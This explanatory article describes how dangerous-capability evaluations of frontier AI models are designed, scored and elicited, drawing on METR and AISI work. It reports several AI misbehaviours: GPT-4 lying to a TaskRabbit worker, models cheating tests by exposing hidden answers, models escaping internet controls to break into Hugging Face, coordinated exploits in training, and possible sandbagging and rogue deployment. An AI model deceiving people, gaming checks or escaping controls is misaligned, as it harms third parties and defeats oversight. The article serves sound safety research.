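# Dangerous-capability evaluations for frontier AI models: how they are designed, and how to test without enabling misuse

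## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and where they came from

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could cause severe harm, or help someone cause it, if a person or the model itself tried. The harms include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and AI systems that run beyond anyone's control. AI companies test their own models this way before release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent groups such as the research nonprofit METR also test them. The results influence whether a company releases a model and what protections it adds.

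Most of this testing concerns frontier models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines these as models that approach or exceed the average ability of the most capable existing models, and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Both conditions matter because a more capable model creates more ways to do harm, and researchers understand a novel model less well.

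CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, reserves the term "dangerous capability" for a skill that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An impressive skill may not meet this definition. A model can write any amount of propaganda, but a propagandist also needs an audience that trusts him, and someone who learns from a model how to enrich uranium still needs centrifuges. Evaluators therefore start with a threat model, which states who causes a harm, by what steps, and which step the AI would make easier. They also need to know what that person could already do, so that they can measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other tools they have. A state laboratory and a lone amateur may get very different uplift from the same model.

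### A phishing test

In 2023 ARC Evals, which later became METR, gave an AI system an email account and a debit card and told it to trick a particular university student into handing over login details with a phishing email. The student was real and had consented, and the researchers planned to intercept any email the system sent and play the student's part themselves. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) describes this test and eleven others, from finding a password in a file system to setting up a Bitcoin wallet to retraining a small language model.

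The system under test was an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt as it carries out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. A language model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent through a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. ARC Evals' scaffold sent the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model wrote out some reasoning and then its next action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The scaffold carried out the action on a virtual machine, added the outcome to the model's input, and the loop began again.

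An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 took more than a hundred actions on the phishing task. Early on, it handed the background research to a copy of itself without naming the student's university, so the copy researched a different person with the same name. The agent then drafted a fluent invitation to a university event, tailored to the wrong person's career. Human graders marked each attempt at a task as complete, partially complete or not complete. Over 48 runs, four agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often proposed sensible plans and carried out many single steps, but then failed to recover when something went wrong.

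### Capability, propensity and safeguards

During the phishing run, the model refused to go on ten times, in about 6% of the agent's actions. Each time, a researcher replaced the refusal with a formulaic sentence, such as a promise to make a plan, and let the model continue from there. The researchers did this because they were testing the agent's ability, not its willingness.

Evaluations of capability, propensity and safeguards are easy to confuse. Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. Safeguards are barriers meant to keep would-be misusers from the capability, such as refusal training, output filters and user monitoring, and evaluations of them test whether they work. Shevlane and colleagues made only one distinction, between dangerous-capability evaluations and "alignment evaluations" of propensity, and they counted a model's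 resistance to malicious users as part of alignment. Treating safeguards separately makes more sense now that many of them sit outside the model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the growth of capabilities separately from the state of safeguards.

The answers can differ, since an obedient model may help a criminal do serious damage and a disobedient one may be too weak to do much harm. *PropensityBench* (2025) scored how readily models took unsafe actions in simulated agent tasks, then plotted the scores against the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. It found little connection. Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, showed a much lower propensity than most of the models with higher ratings. LMArena ratings measure capability only loosely, so the plot cannot establish how capability and propensity relate in general, but it does show that a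 general score cannot replace a propensity test. Some developers already report capability and propensity separately. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, compares the model's virology knowledge with that of human experts in one part, and in another checks whether it makes statements that contradict what it has learned.

Bengio and colleagues cite a competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 AI products. Such failures are a strong reason to measure capability as if the safeguards were absent. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself. Evaluators therefore often ask for a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. Otherwise,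 as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the guardrails can hide how capable the model is. But a high score from a helpful-only model does not show how much an ordinary user could get out of the released product.

Even a well-run capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails a dangerous task might have succeeded with a prompt or tool the testers didn't try. Bengio and colleagues judge that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

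A judgement about risk usually needs all three answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) treats them as "means, motive, and opportunity". It assesses whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all three for a rogue deployment, in which a group of agents keeps working without human approval or knowledge. It concludes that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against attempts to shut it down.

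### How the practice began

ARC Evals began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. OpenAI gave the team early access to several versions of GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the release, lists the tasks the team tried, including phishing, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces on the current server, and hiring people online for small jobs. The team found the model ineffective at replicating itself and acquiring resources on its own. OpenAI noted that this finding was limited because the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better.

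In one famous episode from these tests, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs marketplace, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model wrote that it had a vision impairment. Many retellings leave out how much help the model had. According to METR's *The TaskRabbit example*, the researchers' opening instructions told the model to hire a human and gave it a false name. A researcher operated the web browser for it and, when it got stuck, wrote in the idea of going back to the worker for help. The CAPTCHA expired before the model could use the answer. The model did come up with the lie itself, without being prompted at that point. The episode is therefore some evidence of deception, but the researchers' help makes it very weak evidence of autonomy.

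The team's later tests, on GPT-4 and on Anthropic's Claude, dropped this kind of assistance and kept only the overriding of refusals. They also had a sharper target, which Kinniment and colleagues call autonomous replication and adaptation. An AI system has this ability to the extent that it can, by itself:

- make money, by freelance work or by crime;
- turn money into computing power;
- install its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and scaffold on new machines, and improve them;
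- notice when a strategy fails and try another.

The researchers deliberately left a model's ability to steal its own weights from the developer off the list, because they wanted a result that would still apply if a thief had already taken the weights. They chose this cluster of abilities because it undermines other estimates of risk. Once a system can multiply outside human control, one has to consider what thousands of copies might do over years. The agents they tested were far from being able to do this. But the researchers warned that the tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, and that further training of the existing ones might produce much more competent agents.

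*Model evaluation for extreme risks* appeared in May 2023, between the two rounds of tests, with authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and other organizations. It set out the general argument for the practice. Training produces abilities that developers neither intend nor foresee, and some of these could contribute to extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Existing tests looked for bias, toxic language or falsehood, and few addressed harm on that scale. The paper also argues that regulating particular uses, as the draft EU AI Act did with its "high-risk" applications, would not be enough, because a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous even in an innocuous setting. It therefore recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before, during and after training, and use the results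 to decide whether to continue, whether to release the model and how to secure it.

Shevlane and colleagues also set out the weaknesses of their proposal, calling evaluation necessary but not sufficient. Testers cannot look for a threat that nobody has thought of. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. A pass might also give a company false confidence and lead it to release a risky model.

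Companies have since built such tests into safety frameworks, which are published policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a specified level of capability, called a capability threshold. Companies have not set all of these thresholds in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy on capabilities that could pose serious risks but for which "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear".

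ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave its parent organisation. Its new name, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), appears in its *Updates* on 4 December of that year. METR has since worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and in September 2026 it published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5. People still confuse the old name with ARC-AGI, an unrelated test of general reasoning in which ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus.

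### What evaluators look for

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, persuasion and political strategy. Four areas now take up most of the effort.

The longest-standing worry is that a model might supply expertise in biological or chemical weapons that an attacker lacks. OpenAI's testers put the same questions in this field to GPT-4 and to search engines. They found that the model sometimes saved several hours of research with no loss of accuracy, although many of its answers were too vague or too faulty to use. Since then, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers have said their tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse.

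Models have improved fastest at cyberattacks, because the work happens entirely on computers and training rewards skills that a machine can check. CSIS cites a May 2026 AISI finding that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months.

Tests of autonomous action continue the work that ARC Evals began, checking whether a model can gain resources, copy itself or evade oversight without a person's help. METR also measures autonomy more generally with a model's time horizon. This is the time human experts need for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time.

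AI research is the least obvious entry on the list because the ability to do it harms nobody directly. But a model that can do the work of AI researchers could speed up the development of every other dangerous ability and leave developers less time to prepare safeguards.

### Three routes to harm

Testing for dangerous capabilities can itself create risks. The test material can teach dangerous skills, the tested model or its test environment can get out of the testers' control, and the published findings can help people who want to misuse them.

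A thorough test of a model's weapons knowledge must itself contain such knowledge. Shevlane and colleagues warned that other people could train their own models on its questions and answers. The prompts and training methods that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance can also be misused, since they would work as well for a criminal with a similar model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on dangerous-capability testing as a common interest of rival companies and countries, but identifies methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities as potentially sensitive to share.

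The model being tested is itself a danger, because a good test requires a capable system with its refusals removed and access to real tools. Charnock and colleagues consider a dishonest evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to mount a cyberattack. The model may also escape without anyone's help. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues raised the hypothetical case of a badly run self-copying test in which the model actually copied itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models, running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity evaluation, got around the controls blocking their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, two outside testing partners found that OpenAI models had reached the public internet during their cyber evaluations.

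Publishing evaluation results is hazardous even when the report contains no instructions. Shevlane and colleagues recall the saying that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Similarly, a report that a model has a dangerous capability could attract funding to weapons programmes or show an attacker which model to try. But evaluators cannot withhold all results, because governments and the public need them to judge whether a company's safety claims are true.

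## Turning a feared harm into test tasks

Evaluators build tasks that stand in for a dangerous act, because they cannot let a model carry out the act itself. They write the threat model, split it into steps and identify the steps that currently stop people from causing the harm. They then choose tasks that need the same skills, decide how to score them, time skilled people doing them and check the tasks for faults. Early mistakes matter most, because even a well-built test gives no information about the harm if it tests the wrong step.

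### From the harm to the bottleneck

CSIS pictures the actor on a ladder below a gate to show which step in a threat model matters most. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to bring about, not how severe it would be. The rungs are what the actor already has, such as expertise, money, equipment and staff. A model can add rungs, for instance by writing code or working out why an experiment failed. The remaining gap is the actor's distance to harm.

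Help with one step towards a harm is worth more to someone who can already do the other steps. CSIS describes researchers who in 2026 used AI models to generate thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 working viruses. But they needed specially trained models, their own expertise and extensive laboratory screening. A well-equipped laboratory might therefore gain from such models, while a novice would still be unable to do most of the steps.

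Ordinary benchmarks measure whether a model can do a task. CSIS wants a dangerous-capability evaluation to cover much more:

- the harmful outcome, and the threshold for it;
- the actor, and what the actor already has;
- the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens;
- the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise;
- the human help and physical constraints that remain;
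- any benefit of the same capability to defenders.

AI research that speeds itself up is a good worked example because testing for it requires no hazardous material. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* lists it as one of three threat models in METR's 2025 evaluation, alongside rogue replication and strategic sabotage. The actor is an AI company, which already has most of what it needs, including computers, data and staff. Its main shortage is skilled researchers' time. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that, in some economic models, AI agents that automated this work would compress many years of progress into months.

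The work of an AI researcher splits roughly into engineering, experiment design and judgement. Engineering means writing training code, making it run fast and fixing it when it breaks. Experiment design means turning a vague question into a test that could answer it, by deciding what to vary, what to measure and how much computing power to use. Judgement means picking questions worth asking, telling a real result from a fluke, and abandoning projects that are unlikely to succeed. A company that wanted AI to take over its research would need models that could do all of this.

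Evaluators next need to find out which of these steps still hold models back. METR (2026) found that AI agents used inside the leading companies could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as rebuilding an existing program or making code run faster, provided that progress was easy to verify. The agents were significantly weaker at work that required strategic judgement. Engineering is therefore no longer much of a barrier, and a test of engineering alone would miss the steps that still hold models back. Judgement is also the hardest of the three to test.

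### What a proxy task can show

A proxy task is a safer task that needs the same skill as a dangerous one. Questions about laboratory troubleshooting can stand in for work on a pathogen, and a simulated computer network can stand in for a real company's. In AI research, speeding up the training of a very small language model can be an inexpensive, harmless substitute for speeding up the training of a frontier model.

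Proxy tasks are much better for ruling out a dangerous capability than for confirming one. Suppose a model could not automate AI research without being able to speed up a small training run. A model that fails to speed up the run is then unlikely to be dangerous in this way. But a model that succeeds has shown only one of the skills it would need, and may still be very bad at choosing experiments or keeping a months-long project on track.

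Failing the proxy can be much stronger evidence than passing it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model that can automate AI research fails the proxy 5% of the time, through bad luck or a bad prompt, and a model that can't fails it half the time. A failure then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by ten, while a pass nearly doubles them. If models improve until even the harmless ones fail only 10% of the time, the same test gives little evidence either way, because a failure only halves the odds and a pass raises them by about 6%.

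Even a failure counts only if the step is necessary, the testers have drawn out the model's best performance (a process called elicitation), and the model was trying. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that capable models may deliberately underperform on evaluations, and describes work on automated monitors to catch this.

METR (2026) ran into the limits of proxies in June 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find a ceiling on its abilities, which requires informative failures. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously tested, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper bound without building more hard tasks. It still judged the model probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on the general trend in AI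 progress and on a little information from Anthropic. Some of the more telling evidence came from a separate, open-ended research task, where the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

### Scoring, human baselines and error checks

Evaluators should decide how to score a task before they see any results, or they may be tempted to adjust the scoring to fit what they expected. Scoring takes the least work when a program checks the answer. METR runs a model six times on each task in its main suite, about a thousand runs in all, and human graders could hardly read every one closely. For the small training run, the program can record how long the training takes to reach a fixed level of accuracy. No program can decide whether a research proposal is good, so testing judgement requires experts, or at least a set of expert ratings to compare the model's answers with.

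A score also needs a human baseline, the measured time or success rate of skilled people on the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its baselines are set. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It asks them to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, which reduces the influence of a few very slow attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

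These people start each task without prior context. Someone who already knows a codebase would often be much faster, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelance contractor. It expects its figures to overestimate the time experts need.

Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect, because the people who gave up would presumably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for the failures raised models' time horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth trend barely changed. Human baselines of this kind are therefore better for comparing successive models than for measuring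 exactly how capable each one is.

Baselines also get more expensive as models improve. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. Open-ended problems have no single completion time, because people can always do a little better with more effort. For these, METR (2026) proposes estimating how performance rises with spending for humans and for AI agents, then finding the budget at which humans become the better value. In a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

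Before trusting any of these numbers, evaluators have to check that the tasks work. A task may be impossible or ambiguous, or its answer may be somewhere the model can access. An accessible answer can lead to reward hacking, where the model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring rather than doing the task. METR searches its runs for signs of reward hacking, automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones.

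How METR scores runs in which a model cheats can greatly change the result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the test itself may have caused some of the cheating.

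Faulty tasks can be dangerous as well as misleading. Before the Hugging Face break-in, according to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training received tasks that were impossible by accident. The models used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat, though nobody had told them to carry out cyber operations. Checking that each task has a legitimate solution is therefore also a safety measure.

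Evaluators keep some tasks private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. When METR tests an open-weight model through an outside provider, it requires the provider to retain no data, because the private tasks could otherwise leak during the test. METR also adjusts its scaffold on a small set of development tasks and then measures performance on a separate, larger set. In biology and cybersecurity, secrecy also keeps hazardous material out of circulation. However, outsiders cannot check private tasks for errors and must trust the evaluator that they are fair.

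### METR's task suites

METR built its earlier suites mostly around tasks that a program could score. In 2024 it tested models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o on a general autonomy suite of 77 tasks in 30 families, covering software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one task, the agent had to train a model to classify audio recordings. METR wanted to find out whether an agent could complete technical work on its own, since an AI system would need that ability to cause most of the harms METR was worried about.

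HCAST, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks, followed in 2025. It has 189 tasks, which take skilled people from a minute to more than eight hours, and METR collected over 1,500 hours of human attempts at them. A typical mid-length task, which took people about an hour, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. The task is harmless, but an agent that cannot do it is unlikely to be able to run a research project.

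RE-Bench comes much closer to AI research. It consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, and METR recorded 71 eight-hour attempts at them by 61 human experts. In one problem, the agent may run only small training experiments and must use the results to predict the best settings for a much larger run. This is a fair proxy for experiment design, because the agent must decide which small runs will be most informative. The score is a number rather than a pass or fail, so evaluators can see how far an agent gets.

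METR later combined RE-Bench and part of HCAST with a set of short software tasks to measure time horizons. METR wants each task to be a coherent unit that would be hard to split among many workers. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault, may count as one long task.

Models caught up with the suite quickly. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger version but noted that it still had relatively few tasks too hard for the latest models. Within weeks, METR described the new version as nearly saturated, meaning almost too easy to tell strong models apart. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

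### Why automatic scoring flatters models

A program can score a task only if someone can state exactly what counts as success. That requirement removes much of what makes real work difficult, such as unclear goals, missing background and colleagues who want different things. Training also rewards skills that a program can check, so automatically scored suites tend to draw their tasks from the areas where models are strongest.

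The checks also miss some faults. METR (2025) ran an agent on real software tasks and found that its code often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed manual review. Test cases seldom cover faults such as poor documentation, code that is hard to maintain, or code that doesn't fit the rest of the project. The sample was small and the agent is now old, so the gap may have changed. But METR reports that the same pattern holds more generally, and that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse under holistic scoring.

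More recent evidence comes from inside the AI companies. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that its models did less well on real tasks that employees had assigned than on the more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) estimated that METR time horizons at 80% reliability for comparable models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He extrapolated the METR horizons from a general index of benchmark scores, so his ratios are stronger evidence against forecasts built on METR's chart than against METR's own measurements. His explanation that mechanical scoring selects for clear-cut tasks is still persuasive.

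A test that overstates a model's ability can still help rule out danger, because a model that fails tidy tasks with clear goals will probably fail untidy ones too. But if the model passes, the evaluator cannot tell whether it is close to automating research or has only become very good at problems that computers can mark.

### The tests of Claude Opus 5.5

By September 2026 METR was using far fewer tasks. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks.

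One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the public contest that METR had used for its cost estimates. In the original contest, people compete to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight powerful chips. The task is a direct proxy for the engineering side of AI research and has no obvious maximum score. But past winners' code is public, so a model may have learned some of their tricks in training.

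Another was Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a conceptual-reasoning dataset built from rated arguments. It serves as a proxy for the judgement researchers constantly need to tell whether an argument holds up when no experiment can settle the matter and running code doesn't help much.

METR had used both tasks three weeks earlier on Claude Mythos 5.1. That evaluation also included Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report on it. Together, the three tasks cover much more of a researcher's job than a software suite does. But they were only a supplement to METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, which was based primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member (METR, 2026).

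METR's results from earlier in the year largely explain the change. Its main suite was almost saturated, its 38 hardest tasks had not established an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, and cheating had made its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable. More tasks of the same kind would have been expensive and would mainly have confirmed that models were good at engineering. A few hard, varied tasks could at least test the steps where models still seemed weak. But with only five tasks, one unlucky choice of task can greatly affect the results, which are also harder to compare with those of older models.

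Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that the model's AI research abilities were equal to or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1, and far from enough to replace the company's own scientists and engineers. Anthropic described the outside testing as consistent with this. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Results for the next model illustrate why engineering and judgement need separate tests. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, largely because of its strong performance on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. METR still thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. After the high score on this engineering proxy, weak engineering was no longer a reason to think the model was not dangerous,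 so that argument depended on the remaining steps in automating research.

### Testing judgement directly

In November 2026, METR published a broader set of results on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". The update included much longer tasks and tasks that depend on judgement. In one judgement task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

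Evaluation design is a good proxy for research judgement. The designer has to pick a question worth answering, foresee how a result might mislead and decide what can be done with the time and money available. METR's staff design evaluations professionally, so they are well placed to recognise a good proposal. But they are a small group with their own tastes, and another laboratory might score the same proposals differently.

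Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says that METR rated recent models, including Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The article does not define the bar, but both statements could be true if it marks a competent proposal rather than one METR would want to run. Neither statement is evidence that models can already take over the design of evaluations.

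Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has called for much more work of this sort, welcomed METR's move towards creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. But these tasks need expert scoring, which is slow and yields far fewer data points than a program that can mark a thousand runs. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

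## Getting a model's best performance out of a test

A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill or because the testers failed to draw it out, and the score is the same either way. An agent may have misunderstood the problem, but a bug in its scaffold may also have cut off half the instructions, or it may have stopped to wait for approval when no user was present. In most benchmarks, such mistakes only make a model look a little worse than it is, but they can do real damage in a dangerous-capability evaluation because a low score is often part of the case for releasing the model, and someone may later get better performance from it.

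### Which failures to fix

METR (2024) proposed sorting failures by how easily someone could fix them. Spurious failures have an obvious remedy that would work on almost any task. They include refusals, which a little further training removes, and an agent's habit of submitting its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. Real failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept or losing track of earlier reading, have no obvious remedy. METR calls a failure a tradeoff if the fix would help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of budget on a long task, but telling it to check less would cause mistakes elsewhere.

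Evaluators try to reduce all of these failures on a small development set. On the test set, they repair the spurious failures and generally leave the rest uncorrected. To repair a spurious failure, they can fix the fault and rerun the task, correct the agent's mistake and let it continue, or count the run as a success. If they also corrected the model's technical reasoning, they would be measuring their own skill as well as the model's.

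Distinguishing spurious failures from real ones is partly a matter of judgement. METR suggests that a habit is spurious if an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it, and if it keeps recurring in the same direction. For example, always assuming that a task must be easier than it looks is spurious, while misjudging the remaining budget in both directions is a real weakness. METR described these rules as reasoned guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures divide this way.

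This means a tester who wants a low score could call a fixable failure real. METR therefore recommends that a third party read the transcripts, and treats it as a sign of gaming if the score falls significantly after testers exclude or rerun some attempts. Poor results on easy tasks are another warning sign, because they often mean the elicitation was bad. Testers can also run their whole procedure on a familiar model to see whether it gets roughly the score they expect.

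### A METR evaluation from start to finish

METR first sets up access to the model. For an unreleased model, this includes access controls and debugging unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface. Its staff then choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on the development set. They run the model six times on each test task, with limits on time and on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. All the runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because the infrastructure breaks down and some tasks need repair.

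After the runs finish, the staff check whether the model had enough tokens. They also look for reward hacking, with help from language models and keyword searches, and re-score runs where necessary. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

In November 2025 METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, on a tight schedule. It received an early version on 4 November and another on 7 November, which OpenAI later confirmed as final. On 12 November OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. Such a schedule probably biases scores downward, since testers have less time to find and fix spurious failures.

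### How much the scaffold matters

METR measured this unusually cleanly when it replaced Vivaria, the testing software it built in 2023, with Inspect, AISI's widely used open-source framework. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares five models on the same tasks with both. The table gives their 50% time horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
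| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) |

GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, even though the intervals around their horizons overlap almost completely. Those intervals are wide largely because a different selection of tasks could have given a different horizon. METR removed that source of uncertainty by comparing each model's scores task by task on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed by a larger proportion than o3's, in the other direction, but its scores did not differ significantly.

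METR took the result as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts, though it did not establish why they performed better under Vivaria. Changing the testing software made GPT-4o's time horizon about 50% longer. But the effect may not be stable, because the differences were very minor when METR ran three models on its newer task suite. o3's time horizon, for example, was 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect.

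People also suspect that METR's general-purpose scaffolds understate the abilities of models whose developers have built coding products around them. In ReAct, the simpler of METR's two main scaffolds, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe adds an adviser that plans, several copies of the model that propose actions, and several more that rate the proposals. METR (2026) compared these scaffolds with the developers' own products, Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and Codex for GPT-5. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time and Codex beat Triframe 14.5% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant.

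The products may have had no advantage because companies built them mainly for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, although there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thought that small changes, such as prompts telling the agent not to give up early, might make the products moderately better. A tester therefore can't assume that the most popular scaffold gives the best performance.

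### Tokens, tools, attempts and training

METR checks whether a model had enough tokens by plotting the score the model would have got if every run had stopped sooner. If the curve has flattened, a larger budget would probably add little. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly flattened at 8 million tokens, so METR raised the limit to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. METR also gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may make better use of a long run.

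Tools are harder to provide safely. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber evaluations because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls AISI introduced after agents used that access to act against real people. These controls are sensible, but tests run under them may understate what the same model could do for an attacker with ordinary internet access.

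Repeated attempts matter if the attacker can tell when one has worked and loses little by failing. If a model had a 20% chance of success on each try and the tries were independent, ten tries would give an 89% chance of at least one success. In practice, tries are far from independent. On tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would mostly help with the mixed group.

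METR also calculated the time horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. It was about 10 hours, compared with 2.7 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This greatly exaggerates what anyone could achieve in a single attempt, because METR picked the luckiest agent for each task after seeing the results, which may include cheating.

Fine-tuning can improve a model's use of tools or its skill at the dangerous task itself. METR recommended at least basic fine-tuning in 2024, but did not measure how much it helps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's policy, which lists fine-tuning, better prompts and teams of agents, and ties the effort to the resources that attackers in each threat model would have. The reviewers gave this part of the policy 75%. They wanted to know what resources the company assumed attackers had, and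 how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning. Without those details, an outsider cannot judge whether the company has tried as hard as an attacker would.

### Leaving a safety margin

Testers have a few weeks with a model, while users may have years. If someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, other people can also retrain the model. METR therefore wants evaluators to estimate how much a moderate amount of further work could improve the model's performance, and to add a safety margin to the measured score. Evaluators should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. Another team can later check the declaration by trying to beat the score.

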